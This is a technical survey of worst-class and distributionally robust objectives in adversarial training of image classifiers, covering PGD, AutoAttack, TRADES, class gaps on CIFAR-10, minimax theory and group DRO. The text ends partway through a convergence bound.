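# Worst-Class and Distributionally Robust Objectives in Adversarial Training

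## Adversarial training and the gap between classes

Adversarial training trains classifiers, most often neural networks that label images, to resist small malicious changes to their inputs. It perturbs each input within a fixed limit to raise the model's loss, then updates the model on the perturbed inputs. The standard form minimizes the average loss over the training set, but a low average can hide a class on which the model fails most of the time. On common image benchmarks, accuracy on the weakest class under attack is often less than half the average accuracy. Researchers have therefore proposed objectives that train for the weakest class directly, or for the worst mixture of classes within limits.

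### Attacks and the min-max objective

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) start with an image $x$ that the classifier correctly assigns to class $c$. They define an adversarial example at $x$ as a valid image $z$ that lies within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ and for which the classifier gives its highest score to a class other than $c$. The distance $\epsilon$ is called the perturbation budget. Most of the work on class gaps sets $\epsilon = 8/255$ and measures distance in the maximum norm, written $\ell_\infty$, which is the largest change to any single input value. Image files store the red, green and blue intensity of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so with this budget the attacker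 can change each of these numbers by up to 8.

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimization (ERM): find the model parameters $\theta$ that minimize the average loss over the training set. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside the average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

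Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of images $x$ with labels $y$, $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\ell$ is the loss. The inner maximization is the attack and the outer minimization is the training. If the outer value came close to zero, no perturbation within the budget would fool the model. Papers on class gaps still call this objective ERM because it averages over examples. Below, "ERM" means adversarial training on the average loss.

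Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a neural network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at a random point within the budget, moves every input value a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the result back inside the budget if it has left, and repeats. Their training on the CIFAR-10 images used 7 steps of size 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, and their hardest test used 20 steps. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, which gave them some reason to trust the approximation. This does not rule out a rare, much worse perturbation that gradient-following attacks fail to reach. Adversarial training lowered their wide CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on clean images to 87.3%, from 95.2% when it was trained on clean images. Under 20-step PGD, the adversarially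 trained network's accuracy was 45.8%.

A robust accuracy therefore means little without the name of the attack. Two other attacks appear often alongside PGD. CW is named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who introduced it in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Their original attack searched for the smallest change that flips the label. It used a margin loss, which compares the score of one class with the highest score among the others. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the formula. Mądry and colleagues kept the loss function, ran PGD on it within the fixed budget, and labelled the result CW in their tables.

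AutoAttack is a stricter test of robustness than plain PGD. Croce and Hein built it from four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a rescaled margin loss. The third is FAB, and the fourth is Square Attack, which queries the model without using its gradients. Croce and Hein had found that plain PGD can overstate robustness. Its fixed step size works poorly on some models, and when a model is very confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. On more than 50 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%.

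### TRADES and adversarial weight perturbation

Many of the class-focused methods build on one of two changes to this recipe. TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed, keeps the ordinary loss on the clean image and adds a penalty for predictions that change under attack:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}(f(x),y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}(f(x),f(x'))\Big]$$

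The attack in the second term is designed to move the prediction away from the model's own clean prediction, and it doesn't use the true label. The number $\beta$ (written as $1/\lambda$ in the original) controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. For a ResNet-18, a standard mid-sized image network, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.3% to 81.7% and raised robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6%.

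Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) is meant to reduce overfitting, which is severe in adversarial training. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) reports a network with 84% robust accuracy on its training images after 200 epochs (passes through the data) and 43% on test images. At each training step, AWP perturbs the images, then shifts each layer's weights in the direction that most raises the loss of the whole batch, by no more than a small fraction of the norm of that layer's weights. It computes the gradient at the shifted weights, then removes the shift. A model whose loss stays low under these shifts is in a flat region of the loss surface, and in the paper's experiments flatter regions went with smaller gaps between training and test robustness.

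TRADES and AWP change the loss on an example or a batch, but neither change depends on class, and both leave the outer average as it was.

### The benchmarks

CIFAR-10 is the main benchmark. It has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck), and 1,000 test images for each class. CIFAR-100 also has 50,000 training images, but in 100 classes, with 100 test images for each. One test image therefore changes a class's accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point on CIFAR-10 and by a full point on CIFAR-100, which matters when a result depends on a single class. SVHN contains digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. STL-10 has ten classes of larger images, 96 by 96 pixels, but only 5,000 labelled training images.

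### The gap on balanced data

In *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*, which introduced class focused online learning (CFOL), Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ordinary adversarial training and attacked it with 20-step PGD at a budget of 8/255. Average robust accuracy was 51.4%, with about 74% on the best class and 23.5% on the worst. The table lists this result with others from the same paper, all for models trained on an average loss.

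| Dataset | Training | Attack | Average robust accuracy | Worst-class robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ERM, ResNet-18 | 20-step PGD | 51.4% | 23.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | same network | AutoAttack | 46.4% | 12.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES, larger network | 20-step PGD | 56.9% | 28.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ERM, ResNet-18 | 20-step PGD | 28.2% | 0% |
| STL-10 | ERM, ResNet-18 | 20-step PGD | 36.9% | 5.9% |

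The stronger attack lowered average accuracy by 5 points and nearly halved worst-class accuracy, so a PGD evaluation overstates accuracy most for the weakest class. Worst-class accuracy also varies much more than the average. Over three random seeds on CIFAR-10, Pethick and colleagues measured an average of 51.6% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and a worst class of 20.7% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The "about 23%" in the headline case is one result within that spread.

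Other groups have found similar gaps. Li and Liu (2023), in *WAT*, report 23% for the worst class and 46% on average for TRADES on CIFAR-10. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, trained a ResNet-18 with slightly softened labels and still got 24.2% for the worst class and 52.1% on average.

CIFAR-10 has exactly 5,000 training images in every class, so a shortage of examples, usually the first explanation considered in ordinary machine learning, can't account for its weak classes. The hard classes in the runs of Pethick and colleagues were bird, cat, deer and dog, and similarity between classes looks like a better explanation. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, compared the pattern of strong and weak classes across network designs and found it nearly the same each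 time, with cosine similarities above 0.93 on CIFAR-10. Changing the optimizer or the learning-rate schedule hardly changed the pattern either. The networks confused cats with dogs about as often as dogs with cats, and on CIFAR-100 most errors fell between classes of the same family, such as the several classes of people. This evidence is correlational, but it suggests that the gap between classes comes from the data rather than the architecture.

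Adversarial training's own contribution to the gap between classes is less clear than usually reported. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared errors on clean images under ordinary and adversarial training. The error rose from 11.3% to 34.8% on cats and from 1.8% to 6.1% on cars. The gap between the two classes tripled, from 9.5 to 28.7 points, but cats remained about six times as error-prone as cars. Under attack, the adversarially trained network misclassified 82.7% of cats and 34.3% of cars. The ordinary network misclassified every image at that attack budget, so its results cannot be used for comparison. Pethick and colleagues tested ordinary networks under attacks of several sizes, found that the classes already differed, and concluded that the unevenness is a feature of the dataset. If so, adversarial training enlarges an existing difference in absolute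 terms.

Xu and colleagues also offer a small mathematical model of the effect. Two classes of equal frequency form Gaussian clouds centred at $\theta$ and $-\theta$, one more spread out than the other. The best linear classifier already makes more mistakes on the spread-out class. An attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can push every point towards the other class, so the best robust classifier is the one that would be best if both centres were $\epsilon$ closer to zero in every coordinate. Moving the centres closer together shifts the optimal boundary towards the spread-out class, which raises clean error on that class and lowers it on the compact one. The model accounts for the harm to the hard class without any imbalance in the data, but its prediction for the easy class doesn't match CIFAR-10, where the error on cars more than tripled.

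The gap matters because the average describes an attacker who has no preference among classes. Benz and colleagues point out that a real attacker can target the vulnerable class, which in a driving system might be "human".

### Earlier remedies

Four earlier remedies serve as baselines for the newer methods.

- Cost-sensitive learning, in the version of Benz and colleagues, starts every class at a loss weight of 1 and after each epoch adds 0.05 if the class's accuracy is at or below the overall accuracy, or subtracts 0.05 if it is above.
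- FRL (fair robust learning), from Xu and colleagues, fine-tunes an already robust model and changes the loss weights and perturbation margins of classes whose errors exceed the average by more than a set tolerance.
- BAT (balance adversarial training) adjusts the strength and difficulty of the attack for each class so that the training examples land near the decision boundary, as *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024) describes it.
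- CFA (class-wise calibrated training) adapts the attack strength to each class, in the summary of *GF-Score* (2026), and, as Zhao and colleagues add, also alters how training averages the network's weights over time.

These remedies set weights, margins or budgets by rules their designers chose. FRL comes nearest to an explicit objective, but it still minimizes the average robust error, and its constraint only limits how far each class's error may exceed that average. Such rules can also lower average robust accuracy. The weighting rule of Benz and colleagues raised robust accuracy on the most vulnerable class by around 7 points but lowered the average from 48.8% to 40.2%.

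Choosing the weights by hand is no easier. Li and Liu trained TRADES on CIFAR-10 with a separate weight for the weakest class and divided the remainder equally among the other nine. Raising that weight from 0.05 to 0.15 increased worst-class robust accuracy by 23.1% and lowered the average by 0.09%. Part of this gain came from removing a disadvantage, because 0.05 is half the weight the class would have if all ten were weighted equally. Raising the weight further to 0.25 made both figures worse. Finding a useful weight required knowing the weakest class in advance and searching over its weight alone, and the same search over ten or a hundred weights at once is impractical.

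CFOL and WAT (worst-class adversarial training) each start from a worst-case objective over the classes and derive the class weights from it during training. FAAL (fairness-aware adversarial learning) and CODAT (class optimal distribution adversarial training) later took the same approach.

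## The worst-class objective

Adversarial training on the average loss gives each class a weight equal to its share of the data. Pethick and colleagues replace the average with the largest loss of any class. They first define the class robust risk, which is the expected loss under attack on inputs of one class:

$$L_y(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_y}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

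Here $\mathcal{D}_y$ is the distribution of images in class $y$. With $K$ classes, the worst-class objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{y \in \{1,\dots,K\}} L_y(\theta)$$

In practice, the mean over the training images of class $y$ approximates the expectation. Each $L_y$ averages only over its own class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

Li and Liu use nearly the same objective, but they take the maximum over $K+1$ options, which are the $K$ class risks and the average risk over all classes. The average is a mixture of the class risks and can never exceed the largest of them, so including it does not change the objective's value. It affects only the algorithm that searches for the solution.

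### From a maximum over classes to class weights

The worst class can switch abruptly as the parameters change, which makes the maximum awkward to optimize directly. Pethick and colleagues therefore rewrite it in terms of class weights. Let $p = (p_1,\dots,p_K)$ be nonnegative weights that sum to one. The set of all such vectors is the probability simplex, written $\Delta_K$. Then

$$\max_{y} L_y(\theta) = \max_{p\in\Delta_K} \sum_{y=1}^{K} p_y L_y(\theta)$$

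A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, so the right side is at most the left. Putting all the weight on the class with the largest risk makes the two sides equal. Although the rewriting is exact, it is called a relaxation because it replaces a choice among $K$ classes with a choice from a continuous set.

Writing out $L_y$ gives three nested optimizations, a min-max-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{p\in\Delta_K} \; \sum_{y=1}^{K} p_y \, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_y}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

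The innermost maximum is inside the expectation, so each image gets its own perturbation, while the class weights are outside the expectation and apply to whole classes. Ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 is the special case in which every $p_y$ is fixed at 1/10. Group DRO has the same form, with any predefined groups in place of classes.

The problem is now a game between a model player, who chooses $\theta$, and a class player, who chooses $p$. Against a fixed model, the class player does best by putting all the weight on one class. However, a model trained on that class alone could reach a low loss by giving every image the same label. The weights that lead to a good worst-class model therefore usually cover several classes.

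### A worked example

A two-class problem with a one-dimensional input shows where such weights come from. Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022) analysed a model of this kind in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*. Suppose two equally common classes are normally distributed: a compact class with mean $-2$ and standard deviation 1, and a spread-out class with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The classifier predicts the spread-out class when the input exceeds a threshold $b$, and the attacker can move any input by up to 0.5.

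As in the model of Xu and colleagues, the attack is equivalent to moving each mean towards the other by the budget, here to $-1.5$ and $1.5$, so the robust errors are

$$R_{\text{compact}}(b) = \Phi\big(-(b+1.5)\big), \qquad R_{\text{spread}}(b) = \Phi\Big(\frac{b-1.5}{2}\Big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Setting the derivative of the average error to zero gives $3b^2 + 15b + 6.75 = 8\ln 2$. The larger root, $b \approx -0.08$, is the minimum, and it agrees with the closed form that Tran and colleagues derive.

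Raising $b$ lowers the compact class's error and raises the other's, so the worst-class error is smallest where the two are equal. Solving $b + 1.5 = (1.5-b)/2$ gives $b = -0.5$, where both errors are $\Phi(-1)$, or 15.9%. The table also lists the best thresholds without an attack.

| The threshold minimizes | $b$ | Robust error, compact class | Robust error, spread-out class | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
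| Average error, no attack | −0.34 | 12.3% | 17.9% | 15.1% |
| Average robust error | −0.08 | 7.8% | 21.5% | 14.6% |
| Largest class error, no attack | −0.67 | 20.2% | 13.9% | 17.1% |
| Largest robust class error | −0.50 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

Replacing the average robust objective with the worst-class objective lowers the spread-out class's error by 5.6 points, but raises the compact class's error by 8.1 points and the mean error by 1.2 points.

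Tran and colleagues conclude from their model that fairness and robustness move the decision boundary in opposite directions, but their fair classifier equalizes errors on clean inputs, which here means $b = -0.67$. Under attack, that threshold goes too far and leaves the compact class with an error of 20.2%, almost as high as the 21.5% it was meant to reduce. When all errors are measured under attack, a smaller conflict remains between the average error and the worst-class error.

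Training on a weighted average can reach the worst-class threshold, provided that the weights are right. With weights $w_c$ and $w_s$ on the compact and spread-out classes, the best threshold satisfies

$$w_c\,\varphi(b+1.5) = \frac{w_s}{2}\,\varphi\Big(\frac{b-1.5}{2}\Big)$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. At $b=-0.5$ the two densities are equal, so $w_s = 2w_c$, and the weights are 1/3 and 2/3. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024), in *DRoP*, derive the general rule for two such classes without an attacker: the class proportions should match the ratio of the standard deviations. They tested it by deleting half of each of ten simulated datasets at random, with the deletions divided between the classes so that the remainder had these proportions. On average, ordinary error minimization then put the threshold close to the worst-class optimum.

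Too much weight on the hard class raises the error on the other class. At $w_s = 0.8$ the best threshold moves to $-1.03$, which gives an error of 10.3% on the spread-out class and 32.0% on the compact class. Li and Liu's hand-set weights on CIFAR-10 had the same effect.

### Minimax rules and least-favourable weights

In classical statistics, the weights 1/3 and 2/3 are called a least-favourable prior. A statistician chooses a decision rule without knowing the true state of nature, and each rule has a risk in each state. The minimax rule has the smallest maximum risk. A Bayes rule minimizes the average risk under a prior, which is a set of probabilities for the states. The 2016 paper *Bayes estimator for multinomial parameters and Bhattacharyya distances* defines the least-favourable prior as the one whose Bayes rule has the highest average risk, and notes that under weak conditions this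 Bayes rule is minimax. It also observes that minimax estimators in practice have nearly equal risk in all states.

Here, the classes are the states and the class weights are the prior. In the Gaussian example, the lowest achievable weighted error is 14.6% both at equal weights and at weights of 0.2 and 0.8. It is zero when one class has all the weight. It peaks at 15.9% at weights of 1/3 and 2/3, so these are the least-favourable weights.

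*On the Bayesness, minimaxity, and admissibility of point estimators of allelic frequencies* (2015) states the theorem behind this, which it takes from a textbook by Lehmann and Casella. If the average risk of a Bayes rule equals its largest risk, the rule is minimax and its prior is least favourable. In the example, the larger of a threshold's two errors is at least their weighted average under the weights 1/3 and 2/3. That average is smallest at $b=-0.5$, where it is 15.9%, so every threshold has an error of at least 15.9% on one of the classes. Engineers use the same reasoning to set detection thresholds when they do not know how common each class is. *Design of Data-Driven Mathematical Laws for Optimal Statistical Classification Systems* (2016) notes that the resulting test is also called an equalizer rule.

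With more than two classes, the errors need not all be equal. At an equilibrium between the model and the class weights, all classes with positive weight share the largest risk, while an easier class can keep a lower risk, with weight zero.

The same argument gives a way to check progress. For any class weights, the lowest achievable weighted risk is a lower bound on the worst-class optimum, and the largest class risk of any model is an upper bound. In the example, equal weights place the optimum between 14.6% and 21.5%, and the least-favourable weights make the two bounds equal.

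The bracket is hard to use for neural networks because the lower bound requires the true minimum of the weighted loss, which training is not guaranteed to find. There may also be no single model in balance with any weights. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) avoids this second problem by allowing randomized models, which draw a classifier at random from a set for each prediction.

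Without an attacker, a Bayes classifier can choose the best label separately at each input. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) points out that this does not work for robust risk, because the attacker can move an input into a neighbouring region, so the labels there matter too. The two-step proof still holds under attack, but finding the best classifier for given weights becomes much harder.

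### How it differs from equal accuracy and low variance

Papers on class gaps often call the goal "fairness", a word that covers several objectives with different solutions. Xu and colleagues, for example, aim for "equalized robustness", where the robust error is about the same for every class. In the two-class example, the solution that equalizes the errors also minimizes the largest one. With a third class that the model could separate almost perfectly, the two objectives would have different solutions, because exact equality would require errors on that class as well.

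Diana and colleagues show that a minimax solution is never worse for any group than a solution with equal errors. If every group has error $g'$ in the equal-error solution, the highest group error in the minimax solution is at most $g'$, so no group does worse. Their motivating example is a system that predicts which children are at risk of harm at home. Equalizing accuracy across groups makes such a system worse overall if it can be done only by making more mistakes about some children, with no improvement for the rest.

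A penalty on variance has a similar weakness, because the variance across classes is also low when a network fails on nearly every example. In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, Ma, Wang and Liu (2022) measure fairness by the variance of robust accuracy across classes and add a variance-based penalty to training. In their own experiments, a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 4/255 averaged 3.3% accuracy against 20-step PGD at 16/255, with a standard deviation across classes of under 3 points. Training with a budget of 16/255 raised the average to 23.9% and the standard deviation to about 12 points.

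Variance also rises when a strong class improves. Under a weaker, single-step attack, the larger training budget raised accuracy on ships from 34.2% to 62.4% and lowered it on cats from 12.0% to 7.8%. Both changes increase the variance, but only the drop in accuracy on cats worsens the worst-class objective. Ma and colleagues combine their penalty with the average loss, which discourages the model from performing equally badly on every class. CODAT's objective also contains a variance term, but that term follows from a limit on the class weights.

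Published models can also have a small gap between their best and worst classes while the worst class remains weak. *GF-Score* rates each class by a confidence margin that gives a lower bound on the size of perturbation needed to change the prediction. Of 17 CIFAR-10 models, the one with the smallest gap scored 0.047 on its worst class and only 0.158 on its best. Another model had a gap almost three times as wide, but its worst class scored 0.335, more than double the first model's best. Comparisons between models are rough because the scores depend on how confident each model's outputs are, but ranking these two by gap would clearly favour the wrong one.

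### The case for the objective, and the objections

The argument for training on the worst class is that an attacker can choose which class to attack, any class may turn out to be critical, and average accuracy hides failures on individual classes.

Suppose an attacker picks classes in proportions $q_y$. The model's expected loss is then $\sum_y q_y L_y$, and the attacker can raise this to the largest $L_y$ by always picking the class with that loss. The worst-class objective is therefore the right one against an attacker who knows which class is weakest and is free to target it. Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, and Benz and colleagues made it earlier. Someone tampering with road signs, for example, can look for the most vulnerable sign. Many attackers have less freedom, such as someone who needs a particular image misclassified and cannot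 choose its class.

An attacker with a free choice would also consider how much damage each error does. The classical minimax test accounts for this by weighting each class's error rate by the damage and equalizing the results. If an error on the spread-out class does twice as much damage as one on the compact class, the best threshold in the Gaussian example moves from $-0.5$ to about $-0.82$, with errors of 12.3% on the spread-out class and 24.7% on the compact one. Weighting each $L_y$ by a known amount of damage is easy. It is harder when the damage also depends on which wrong label is predicted. Mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign is worse than mistaking it for a give-way sign, but an error-based $L_y$ counts the two mistakes equally.

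Pethick and colleagues support the second premise with the example of a stop sign. A sign-recognition system could have 99% average accuracy and still never recognize one. But designers who know that stop signs are critical can give that class more weight. The worst-class objective makes most sense when designers don't know in advance which class will matter, or when every class matters about equally.

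Even then, some classes are harder than others. *Fairness With Minimal Harm* (2019) defines a group's noise as the smallest risk achievable with unlimited data, and argues that when noise differs between groups, perfect equality requires doing harm. *GF-Score* adds to the evidence that difficulty on CIFAR-10 comes from the images. Cat was the weakest class in 13 of the 17 models and dog in the other four, even though the training methods varied. This is a good argument against expecting equal accuracies, but a weaker one against the worst-class objective, because a hard class may still be far from its own limit. In the Gaussian example, the spread-out class is inherently harder, yet a better threshold still removes about a quarter of its errors.

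The objection is much stronger when a class has reached its limit. Suppose that wrong labels keep the error on one class at 40% or more, whatever the model. The maximum then cannot fall below 40%, and a model with errors of 10% on all other classes scores no better than one with errors of 39%. Training also keeps putting weight on the noisy class, where it does no good, at the expense of classes that could improve. Zhi and colleagues also warn that concentrating weights on a single class may make training unstable and harm generalization. A class at its limit is hard to tell from a neglected one using training losses alone.

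The third premise, that averages hide failure, is the best supported. In *GF-Score*, two of five ImageNet models had positive average scores but scored zero, to three decimal places, on at least one class. It follows that researchers should report results for each class. Training on the maximum also requires a value judgement, that the worst-off class has priority over the total. The paper's worst-class measure draws this priority from the philosopher John Rawls's maximin principle, which ranks arrangements by how well the worst-off do.

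Two refinements reduce the harm to strong classes. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) considers only models in which no group's risk could fall without another's rising, and picks the one whose highest group risk is smallest. This rules out needless errors on strong classes when a noisy class determines the maximum. Diana and colleagues instead set a ceiling $\gamma$ on every group's error and minimize the average error subject to that limit. In the Gaussian example, a ceiling of 18% gives a mean error of 15.1%. Lowering the worst error from 21.5% to 18% adds 0.4 points to the mean, and lowering it another 2.1 points, to 15.9%, adds 0.8 more. Stopping short of the worst-class optimum can therefore be the better choice unless the worst class has absolute priority.

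### Cross-entropy and error rates

The Gaussian example counts errors, but training a neural network requires a loss with useful gradients, usually the cross-entropy. For one image this is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gives to the true label. Diana and colleagues note that no efficient general algorithm minimizes classification error directly, so a substitute is necessary.

A class's cross-entropy $L_y$ limits its robust error. If an attack causes a misclassification, the true label has a probability of at most 1/2, so the loss is at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The class's robust error is therefore at most $L_y/0.69$, and a very low worst-class cross-entropy guarantees a low worst-class error. The bound is weak for hard classes and useless once $L_y$ reaches 0.69, because it is then at least 100%.

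Above that range, the two measures can rank models differently. The constructed example below has two models and two classes, and each probability is the one a model assigns to the true label under attack.

| Model | Class | Error | Probability when wrong | Probability when right | Mean cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | 10% | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 1 | Q | 30% | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
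| 2 | P | 35% | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 2 | Q | 30% | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

Model 2 has a lower worst-class cross-entropy than model 1 (0.51 against 0.70) but a higher worst-class error (35% against 30%). Because cross-entropy has no upper limit, a few very confident mistakes give class P a high loss in model 1. A class player using cross-entropy would put all the weight on P in model 1, although Q has three times as many errors. A few mislabelled images can have the same effect, which makes the noisy-class problem worse.

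Pethick and colleagues give the class player the zero-one loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The weights then follow the error rates, and no single image can count for more than one error. The model player still needs a differentiable loss, so the two players optimize different quantities. Li and Liu use the TRADES loss for both players, which avoids this inconsistency, but the weights may then not follow the error rates.

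## Relation to group distributionally robust optimization

The worst-class objective is a case of distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which trains a model for the worst data distribution in a chosen set. Writing $\mathcal{Q}$ for this uncertainty set, the general objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

ERM on clean images is the special case in which $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the training distribution. A larger set is useful because, if it contains the test distribution, the expected test loss cannot exceed the DRO objective (MIT lecture notes, 2024). However, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) warn in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that a very general set can produce overly pessimistic models, fitted to distributions that are unlikely to occur. Most of the work in DRO therefore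 goes into choosing the set.

### Moving inputs and reweighting data

Test data can be harder than training data because the images themselves have changed or because hard images have become more common. The literature uses "robust" for protection against either shift, but the two shifts require different uncertainty sets.

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of distributional robustness by how they measure distance between distributions. An f-divergence, such as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same points. Distributions within a given f-divergence of the training data can make existing images more or less frequent but cannot add new ones. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution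 into the other, so a Wasserstein ball around the training data also contains distributions that include new images.

Let $c(z,z')$ be the cost of moving an example $z=(x,y)$ to $z'=(x',y')$. The Wasserstein distance is the average cost of the cheapest plan for turning $P$ into $Q$:

$$W_c(P,Q) = \inf_{M\in\Pi(P,Q)} \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim M}\big[c(z,z')\big]$$

where $\Pi(P,Q)$ is the set of all such plans. Sinha and colleagues make the cost infinite whenever $y \ne y'$, so an attacker can alter an image but not its true label.

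A Wasserstein ball limits the average movement, whereas ordinary adversarial training limits the movement of each image. Suppose flipping the prediction takes a change of 2 units on one image and 12 units on another. An attacker who may move each image by up to 8 units can flip only the first. If the limit is instead an average of 8 units per image, the attacker has 16 units to divide between the two and can flip both, since that takes 14.

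*A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2022) closes this gap with a different cost function, which equals the ordinary distance up to $\epsilon$ and is infinite beyond it. Reaching any distribution at a finite distance then requires moving no image by more than $\epsilon$, so the average movement is also within $\epsilon$ and the limit on the average has no effect. The problem reduces to choosing the worst perturbation for each image separately, which is the objective of Mądry and colleagues. The paper proves the equivalence for PGD training, TRADES and MART, a variant that gives more weight to examples on which the model has low confidence.

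For other cost functions, a duality result turns the search over distributions into a search over single examples:

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta,z)] \;=\; \inf_{\gamma\ge 0}\Big\{\gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{z_0\sim P_0}\Big[\sup_z\big(\ell(\theta,z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big)\Big]\Big\}$$

On the right, the attacker may move each example any distance but incurs a penalty of $\gamma$ per unit of cost. Sinha and colleagues fix $\gamma$ in advance instead of the radius $\rho$. If the loss is smooth in the input and $\gamma$ is large enough, the bracketed expression has a single peak, which gradient ascent finds quickly. Their convergence guarantee depends on this single peak and covers only small to moderate perturbations. Networks with ReLU units, the usual choice, are not smooth, and finding the worst perturbation for them is NP-hard.

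Bui and colleagues could not get reasonable accuracy from this method on their benchmarks, so they adjust $\gamma$ during training and replace the hard limit at $\epsilon$ with a steeply rising penalty. For a large network on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.1% to 53.0% with PGD training and from 53.8% to 54.5% with TRADES. Part of the gain may come from stronger training attacks. By the end of one run, 78% of pixel changes exceeded $\epsilon$, though none by more than 10%. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) develops attacks whose budget applies to the whole distribution, along with certified bounds on accuracy under attack.

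Because changing a label has infinite transport cost, every distribution in the ball has the same class proportions as the training data, whatever the ball's radius. Putting more weight on the weakest class therefore requires a mechanism other than moving inputs.

### The group DRO objective and algorithm

Sagawa and colleagues supply that mechanism for groups known in advance. They assume that the training distribution is a mixture of $m$ groups with distributions $P_1,\dots,P_m$, and they let the uncertainty set contain every other mixture of the same groups:

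$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{\sum_{g=1}^m q_g P_g : q\in\Delta_m\Big\}$$

As with class weights, the worst case is a single group, so the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g\in\{1,\dots,m\}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

One test case is Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut from photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. The model must classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird, but 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. A model can therefore score well by using the background. Crossing the two kinds of bird with the two backgrounds gives four groups. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. Ordinary training reached 97.3% accuracy on average but only 60.0% on the worst group.

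Their algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, starting from equal weights, and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group $g$ uniformly at random and draw an example $(x,y)$ from it.
2. Compute the loss $\ell(\theta,x,y)$ and multiply $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q\,\ell)$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to one.
4. Update the model with the gradient of the loss on this example, multiplied by $q_g$.

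Suppose two groups each have weight 0.5, the step size is 0.1, and an example from the first group has a loss of 2. The first group's weight grows to $0.5\,e^{0.2} \approx 0.61$, and rescaling gives weights of 0.55 and 0.45. A group whose losses stay high gains weight round after round. Since step 1 picks all groups equally often, the multiplication in step 4 makes the average update point along the gradient of the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g L_g$, where $L_g$ is the expected loss on group $g$. In practice, Sagawa and colleagues process examples in batches, and training takes less than 5% longer than ordinary gradient descent.

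An earlier group DRO algorithm put its weight on whichever group currently had the worst average loss. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings, and their gradual update also allows a convergence proof. For convex, bounded losses with bounded gradients and parameters, the average of the models over $T$ steps has an expected worst-group loss within

$$m\,\sqrt{40\cdot\frac{R^2G^2 + H^2\ln m}{T}}$$

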